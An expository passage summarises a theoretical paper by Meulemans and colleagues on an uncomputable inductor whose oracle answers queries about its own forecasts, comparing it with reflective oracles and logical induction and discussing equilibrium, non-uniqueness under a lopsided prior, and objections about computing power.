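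The inductor is a predictor whose forecasts are a weighted sum of the forecasts of all machines in a certain class, with weights that total at most 1. These machines can query an oracle about the inductor's forecasts. Each query specifies a history, a possible next bit and a threshold, and the oracle reports whether the inductor gives that bit a probability above the threshold. As with a reflective oracle, the answer is undetermined only when the probability equals the threshold. The definition is circular because the forecasts depend on the machines, which in turn depend on the oracle's answers about the forecasts, but Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent oracle exists for every prior they allow.

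| | Reflective oracle | Oracle for the inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of a question | Any oracle machine | The inductor's next forecast |
| Machines that may never produce an output | The oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 and 1 | The missing probability stays missing |
| Agents' priors | May differ | Must be the same |
| Questions a machine may ask | No limit | A limited number for each bit of output |
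| Planning | Over an infinite future | A finite number of steps, which can grow |

For example, if a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops, the inductor uses exactly those probabilities in its average. This removes one source of arbitrariness and brings the inductor closer to ordinary Solomonoff induction.

Before writing each bit, a machine calculates a number N without consulting the oracle, and it may then query the oracle at most N times. Finding the exact value of an action can take infinitely many queries, so an agent with the inductor has to approximate. If it looks further ahead and reduces its error over time, its play still approaches a subjective equilibrium that allows for private information. Meulemans and colleagues present the two oracles as alternatives with different drawbacks and leave combining their advantages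 to others.

The new inductor has features of both reflective-oracle induction and logical induction. Like a logical inductor, it reveals only its own forecasts, and the machines behind them can react to them, just as traders can react to the prices they test. A reflective oracle instead lets an agent ask about any machine directly. But a logical inductor is a computable process that improves with time, while the new inductor counts the output of every machine in its class, however long that machine takes to produce it. The new inductor is therefore as uncomputable as one would expect of Solomonoff induction with extra powers, and in this respect it resembles the reflective oracle.

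Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior always determines a single inductor, but an example with a lopsided prior suggests that it does not. Suppose that 90 per cent of the weight belongs to a machine that queries the oracle on whether the inductor gives a first bit of 1 a probability above 1/2, and then outputs the answer. If the oracle always answers 1, the inductor gives a first bit of 1 a probability of at least 0.9, and if it always answers 0, a probability of at most 0.1. Either answer is therefore correct, as with the machine that repeats a reflective oracle's answer about itself. The new oracle's answer can thus also be left undetermined, and the agents now have to share a prior as well as an oracle.

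The objections about computing power also apply to the inductor. The agent and its world use the same oracle, so the agent is again as powerful as its world, and its forecasts take account of calculations that no physical agent could finish. Meulemans and colleagues compare the inductor to a neural network trained on records of agents predicting each other. The network also forecasts without simulating anyone, but its forecasts are imperfect, so it can improve them by reasoning explicitly through a few levels of "I expect that she expects", which adds computation but no new information. They write that this reasoning would be redundant for an agent with a perfect inductor. The theory therefore can't be used to determine when further thought is worth the extra computation.
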